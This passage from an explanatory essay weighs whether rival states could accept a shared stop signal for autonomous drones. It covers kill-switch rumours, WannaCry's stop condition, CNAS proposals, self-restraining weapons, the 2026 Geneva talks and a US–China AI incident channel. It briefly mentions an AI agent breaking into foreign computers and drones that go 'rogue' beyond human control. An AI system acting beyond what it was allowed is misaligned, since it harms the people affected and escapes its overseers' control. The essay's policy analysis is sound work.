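| The government that sold it | Enforce conditions on how the buyer uses it | Many buyers would go elsewhere |
| The UN Security Council | Disable weapons by a vote | Russia, China or another permanent member could veto it |

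A state would have to concede more to accept a mutual signal than to accept any of these, because the country it bought the weapon to fight would hold the signal. The Security Council comes closest to a neutral holder, but it could not vote in time to stop a flash war.

Zittrain conceded that a kill switch might fail when the weapon's owner needed it or, worse, activate when the owner didn't want it to. Tank crews likewise start their engines without a key because they would rather risk a theft than be stranded in battle. He also warned that kill switches might encourage governments to export more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if thieves learned to bypass the switches.

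Rumours of secret kill switches already circulate. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) repeats a claim that French-made processors in exported military equipment could be shut down remotely. No public demonstration of such a shutdown is known.

A similar rumour caused a political dispute in Europe in March 2025. The United States had just paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but offered no proof. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 denied that it existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

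The evidence supports a less dramatic worry, which is that most foreign air forces flying the F-35 depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington withheld these, the fighters could still take off, but they would become less effective and harder to maintain over the following weeks and months. This gives the United States leverage over an ally without any secret code, but it works far too slowly to stop a battle.

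The rumour did political damage even though it was unproven. Portugal's defence minister said that month that American unpredictability was a reason to reconsider buying the aircraft. The suspicion was about an ally, and the alleged switch probably did not exist. A government that agreed to a mutual stand-down would have to justify giving a real switch to an enemy.

### The stranger who stopped WannaCry

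On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread through more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, which forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. He registered it for about $10 so that he could track the infections.

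Hutchins had stopped the outbreak without knowing it. Each copy of WannaCry contacted the address before doing any damage, and shut down if it received a reply. He later suggested that the program's makers had meant this as a defence against researchers. Researchers study such programs on sealed-off computers that often answer every web request, so a reply could mean that somebody was watching.

A military critic would see this as the worst case. A stranger took apart a captured copy, found a stop condition and used it to halt almost every other copy within hours, for the price of a lunch. An enemy who recovered one northern drone from the sea could look for a similar stop condition.

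But anyone could trigger WannaCry's stop condition by registering the address, because the program did not check who had replied. If it had required a digital signature, Hutchins could not have produced the reply even after reading all the code. The case is therefore good evidence that enemies will find a secret stop condition, but little evidence about whether they could forge a signed order. It also suggests that the most dangerous stop condition in a drone may be one its owner doesn't know about, such as a leftover test command or a software fault. A state would not remove those by refusing to build in a mutual signal.

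The shutdown was also incomplete. Some company networks blocked the web request, so the program kept running on their computers. Other people released versions with a different address or no check, and attackers tried to knock Hutchins's address offline so that WannaCry would spread again. A state could likewise accept a stop signal in its existing drones and leave it out of the next model.

### How much could a state limit its exposure?

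Several of the objections assume that either government can send the signal alone, that it stops every drone, and that the stop lasts until somebody orders the fighting to resume. A state could agree to a more limited signal. The table applies the model to four versions, again with B at 100 and illustrative values for the rest.

| Version of the signal | q | L | The signal pays while s is below |
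|---|---|---|---|
| Either side can stop everything indefinitely | 2% | 20 | 10% |
| The stop lapses after ten minutes unless both sides extend it | 1.5% | 8 | 19% |
| It applies only to drones over the strait, not to those guarding the coasts | 1.5% | 5 | 30% |
| Both governments must sign | 1.6% | 20 | 8% |

A time limit reduces the loss from a false stop, because North's drones would start fighting again after ten minutes. It also reduces the benefit, since the two governments might not agree on a longer ceasefire before the limit ran out. Ten minutes may still be enough for South to strike, if some of its drones ignore the order.

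Limiting the scope would keep North's coast defended during a false stop. But a battle that had already reached the coast would continue, and drones that rely on GPS might misjudge which side of the boundary they were on.

A joint signature gives the lowest limit in the table, because a genuine order is less likely to get through when both governments have to sign it. It is still probably the most valuable of the three changes, since it reduces s itself. South could no longer halt an attack just as it was succeeding, because North would refuse to sign. South would have to steal North's key or find a flaw in the drones' software. A minister could also truthfully tell parliament that no valid order could stop the country's weapons without its own government's signature. But the signal would work only when both governments wanted to stop, so it could end a war that neither had meant to start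 but could not rescue the side that was losing.

No signing arrangement fixes a flaw in the software that checks the signatures. North could follow Frankel's suggestion of dividing up the codes by splitting its drones into ten groups of 100 that use different keys, and preferably different software. One stolen key would then stop 100 drones instead of 1,000. But the two governments would have to send ten separate orders, which would take about 83 seconds on the slow radio link if each order took 8.3 seconds.

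Refusing the signal is also risky, because a force that nobody can stop endangers its owner too. A northern drone could fire on its own side, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. For most of this danger, a state needs only a way to recall its own forces. A mutual signal helps in the narrower case where a government wants to stop but is afraid to unless its enemy does too.

But a state that installs an own-side recall has already accepted part of this risk, because the enemy can also attack the recall's receiver, its key and the software that checks the order. A mutual signal should therefore be judged by the risk it adds. Suppose the recall already gives South a 4% chance of halting North's drones, and a jointly signed mutual order on the same receiver raises that to 5%. The additional expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, against an expected gain of 1.6. A force with no recall, like America's nuclear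 missiles, would have to count the full 5%, an expected loss of 1. The signal would still be worth adding to such a force on these numbers, but by a much smaller margin, and a general who put L at 40 instead of 20 would refuse it.

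## On what terms might states accept one anyway?

Most of North's objections concern a signal that South could send by itself. But two forces can also halt together without either gaining power over the other's weapons, and several arrangements fall between these two.

### Five designs, ranked by enemy control

A pause request gives the enemy the least control over a state's forces. South sends a standard message to a northern commander's screen, and he decides whether to recall his drones. The two commands could instead agree to stop, after which each recalls its own drones. A jointly signed order goes further, because every drone on both sides obeys the same message. A neutral state could send the order if both governments had consented in peacetime. The design that gives the enemy the most control lets either government stop both forces without the other's agreement.

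This comparison of their speed assumes that a message takes 10 seconds to send, that an officer needs two minutes to decide, and that the neutral state needs only 30 seconds because it applies agreed criteria. Timing starts when South decides it wants to stop.

As before, a design is worth having if its expected gain, qB, exceeds its expected loss, sL, with B set at 100. Both forces already have an own-side recall, so the table includes only the risk that each design adds.

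| Design | What South can do to northern drones | Time to stop | qB | sL | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause request | Nothing | 140 seconds | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Agreement, then separate recalls | Nothing | 150 seconds | 1.4 | 0.25 | +1.15 |
| Jointly signed order | Stop them if it steals North's key or hacks the drones | 140 seconds | 1.6 | 0.45 | +1.15 |
| Neutral sender | Stop them if it deceives or hacks the neutral state | 50 seconds | 1.8 | 0.85 | +0.95 |
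| Either enemy alone | Stop them whenever it likes | 10 seconds | 2.0 | 3.25 | −1.25 |

The values are illustrative. In one design, there is a 5% chance that a false pause request makes a commander hesitate, with a loss of 2. In the other four, there is a 5% chance that South breaks its word and keeps some drones fighting, with a loss of 5. The last three also let South halt the whole northern force against the northern government's will, with a loss of 20. The chance of that is 1% with a joint signature, 3% with a neutral sender and 15% if South needs nobody's permission.

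The signal that South can send alone is the only one that fails the test, and also the only one fast enough for the two patrols that meet in 18 seconds. A drone flies nearly 8 kilometres in 140 seconds, so the designs a state might accept could at best keep a skirmish from spreading.

A joint signature saves almost no time over separate recalls, because somebody on the other shore still has to decide. In the table, its extra gain and extra risk are both 0.2, so they cancel out. If a government put the loss from a hostile halt at 40 instead of 20, the balance would fall to 0.95 for the joint signature and 0.35 for the neutral sender, but stay at 1.15 for separate recalls.

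### A mutual halt with no shared off-switch

With separate recalls, both forces stop, but every order a northern drone obeys comes from North. South has no key that works on northern drones. Stealing one would give it no more than it could already have gained by attacking North's own recall system. If northern radar shows that South is cheating, North can order its drones to resume within seconds.

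The two states would need a hotline between their military commands, agreed wording, and officers authorized to recall drones without first asking a minister. Each state could rehearse by recalling its patrols on a quiet day while the other watched on radar. A rehearsal would show how many drones respond when their signals aren't jammed, but not how many would respond under jamming.

Jamming is a serious weakness of this design, because it may stop North from reaching its own drones near the southern coast. South could switch off its jammers once the commands had agreed, but those drones would still be attacking when it did.

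North could also sign the recall order and send it over the hotline for South to broadcast from close to the drone. If South used a 1,000-watt transmitter as close to the drone as the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example, the order would arrive 100 times as strong as the jamming. The signature and a short expiry time would stop South from altering the order or saving it for later. However, the drones would have to listen on a channel the enemy can use, which gives hackers a way to reach them. No force is known to have built such a system.

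The larger problem is that separate recalls depend on a promise. Either commander may wait for the other to stop first, and a new government may not honour what the last one agreed. A jointly signed order would at least go to South's drones as well, though South might have reprogrammed some to ignore it.

### Smaller bargains

North and South could also agree on a signal that covers much less, such as a jointly signed order that applies only to 50 patrol drones, only in peacetime, and only for five minutes. North might then lose 1 instead of 20 from a hostile halt. If the signal still had a 1% chance of averting a war, the expected gain would be 1, so North should accept the signal even if it thought South was almost certain to abuse it. But the 1% chance holds only if accidental wars mostly begin with patrols.

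States might find it easier to start with uncrewed boats than with aircraft. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers only 1.4 kilometres in the 140 seconds that a joint decision takes, so people would have a better chance of stopping an encounter before it became a fight.

Limiting the signal to peacetime protects a state that has gone to war deliberately, but the states would have to define when peacetime ends. If either may suspend the arrangement by giving notice, a nervous government will probably do so in a crisis, when an accident is most likely. The other state might also take the notice as preparation for an attack.

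States would find a pause easier to accept if their forces could still defend themselves. But if every drone may return fire, one stray shot can restart the battle. The two sides could reserve self-defence for crewed ships, crewed aircraft and the coasts. A drone under attack would then have to fly away or be lost, which is a small concession as long as the drones carry nobody.

### What CNAS recommends for uncrewed ships and aircraft

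The most detailed proposals for limited bargains of this kind concern the United States and China. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) considers confidence-building measures, which are agreements to share information, follow common rules or hold forces back so that neither side misreads the other. It treats large numbers of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air as probably inevitable, so it looks for rules rather than a ban.

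CNAS proposes that the United States first declare that it will apply existing safety agreements to its uncrewed vessels and aircraft, a step that needs no Chinese consent. The two countries would then make small amendments to those agreements and negotiate wider rules later. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) explains that the agreements need changing because a 2014 US–China memorandum seems to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not point lasers at people, but it doesn't cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

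The wider rules would include radio frequencies for crewed ships to communicate with uncrewed ones, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. In a crisis, either military could announce zones where its uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. Each state would also warn the other when one of its machines had "gone rogue", meaning nobody controlled it any longer.

Such a warning is close to a stand-down signal, although it doesn't stop the weapon. If North reported that it had lost control of a drone, South would know that nobody had ordered the attack and could shoot the drone down without fearing that North would treat this as a new attack. But South would have to believe the report, and North could send a false one to disown a deliberate strike.

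CNAS also points out that the other side can see where a drone is, how it moves, what lights and markings it has and sometimes whether it is armed, but not whether a person is controlling it or what its software will do when something comes too close. North and South would therefore do better to agree that drones will turn away and stay 10 kilometres apart than to agree only that they will have peaceful intentions.

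Either country could suspend almost all of these measures at any time, which makes them easier to accept but also means they may not survive a crisis. CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise, in which participants work through an imagined scenario, and concluded that one or both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single exercise with no real forces at risk.

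Past agreements have limited confrontations between rival militaries without ending them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for incidents at sea in 1972, and collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, though Soviet warships still rammed American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border before their troops clashed there in 2020. Because of those agreements, the soldiers fought with fists and clubs rather than guns, which may have saved lives.

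Shugart adds a reason why governments might not want to stop their drones in a crisis. Losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew, so a government can use drones as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, showing resolve without killing anyone. If that is right, some drone fights replace worse ones, and a signal that ended them quickly would be worth less than is assumed in the model. But this depends on both sides keeping the fight small, which is difficult when their software reacts within seconds.

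Calls to the hotline might also go unanswered. According to CNAS, Beijing tends to treat military communication links as a reward for good behaviour, whereas Washington wants them most when relations are worst. China also tends to see trust as a condition for inspections, while Western governments hope that inspections will create trust.

### Weapons that restrain their owner

A state could instead build weapons that limit its own attacks without any message from the enemy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It discusses two mechanisms relevant to a stand-down and describes both as speculative.

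In 1987, Eric Drexler proposed the active shield, a weapon that its owner can use only for defence. In the strictest version, it stays locked until its sensors detect an enemy attack. A locked northern drone could not start a war, and because the lock does not depend on a radio order, South would have no stop key to steal.

The arrangement would then depend on how the weapon detects an attack. Patell and Guest point out that the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons for a first strike, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would also have a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knows how to manipulate. A shield would reassure rivals only if they could check that it was genuine, that it made up enough of the arsenal, and that the owner wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

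A plain mistake would be just as harmful over the strait. A shield that misclassified a drifting drone as an attempted seizure, as the northern software did, would unlock. South's shields would then detect real gunfire and unlock too.

Patell and Guest think a simpler rule might be more robust, such as a geofence that disables a weapon outside a permitted area. The weapon has to determine only its location, not who started the war. They accept that an enemy could still try to deceive it, and the false satellite positions in the Black Sea and the Baltic show one way to do so.

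Under automatic degradation, by contrast, the weapons are usable from the start, but a mechanism locks or destroys some of their owner's important assets if evidence shows that the owner has struck first. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that cuts power to military data centres. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

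North and South could apply this to a ceasefire by having North's launchers lock for an hour if sensors recorded a northern attack after the stop. South would then try to fake the attack. Patell and Guest compare this deception with the kind used to keep an active shield locked. An enemy has to hide evidence to keep the shield locked, and jamming may be enough, but it has to create false evidence to trigger degradation. That is harder if the sensors need a signed message but may be easier if they rely on radar or vibrations. If South could fool the sensors, it would have much the same power as if it could send the stop signal on its own.

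Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. Separate recalls would require much less of a state, because a person decides each time and no sensor can lock a country's weapons by mistake.

### What Geneva decided in November 2026

An international treaty could require some of the equipment for a mutual halt, particularly a working recall in every autonomous weapon. The main talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

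An expert group finished three years of work in September, and its chair told a UN committee that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report was meant to set out elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. An earlier draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In March, ThePrint reported that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over such weapons.

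It remains unclear whether the agreed text requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon after launch. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement. Neither that report nor Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) mentions a signal that both sides' weapons would obey.

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Early on 21 November, the conference settled for a two-year mandate to work on an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Anews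 quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that this possibility is "still open".

Support for binding rules is broad, though the counts measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which lists 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted one fairly soon. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

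Supporters argue that people can't reliably predict what these weapons will hit. Some add that the laws of war place duties on states and individuals, not machines, so it may be unclear who answers for a mistake. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Associated Press attributes the American and Russian position to wanting more freedom to develop such weapons (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Turkey told the UN talks that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. It also stated for the record that references to control in the text create no new legal standard and don't require a person to control a weapon directly at every stage.

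These positions have changed little in five years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations at the previous review conference, and said China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on making them. Human Rights Watch suggested avoiding the convention's consensus rule by making a separate treaty, as states did for landmines. That could produce rules sooner, but the states that object could stay out, and a mutual stand-down needs both enemies to take part.

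If the new instrument did require a recall, two rivals that accepted it would each have the equipment to recall their own forces, but they would still have to agree on when to use it.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). An American offer to put stop-signal receivers in both countries' drones would probably meet the same suspicion. Even so, the two countries agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of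 nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, American officials announced plans for an AI-incident channel with China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit that followed ended without a formal agreement on AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There is no known public evidence that it was working by December.

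Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even on Bessent's account, the understanding might not cover a patrol drone that opens fire by mistake, since nobody would call that a major operation.

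The planned US-China AI incident channel could at most carry a pause request or help two commands agree on separate recalls. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal mainly with accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments would first have to make their AI companies report such incidents and agree which ones are serious enough to pass on. To use the channel for a clash between drones, they would also have to involve their armed forces, which usually keep their mistakes secret.
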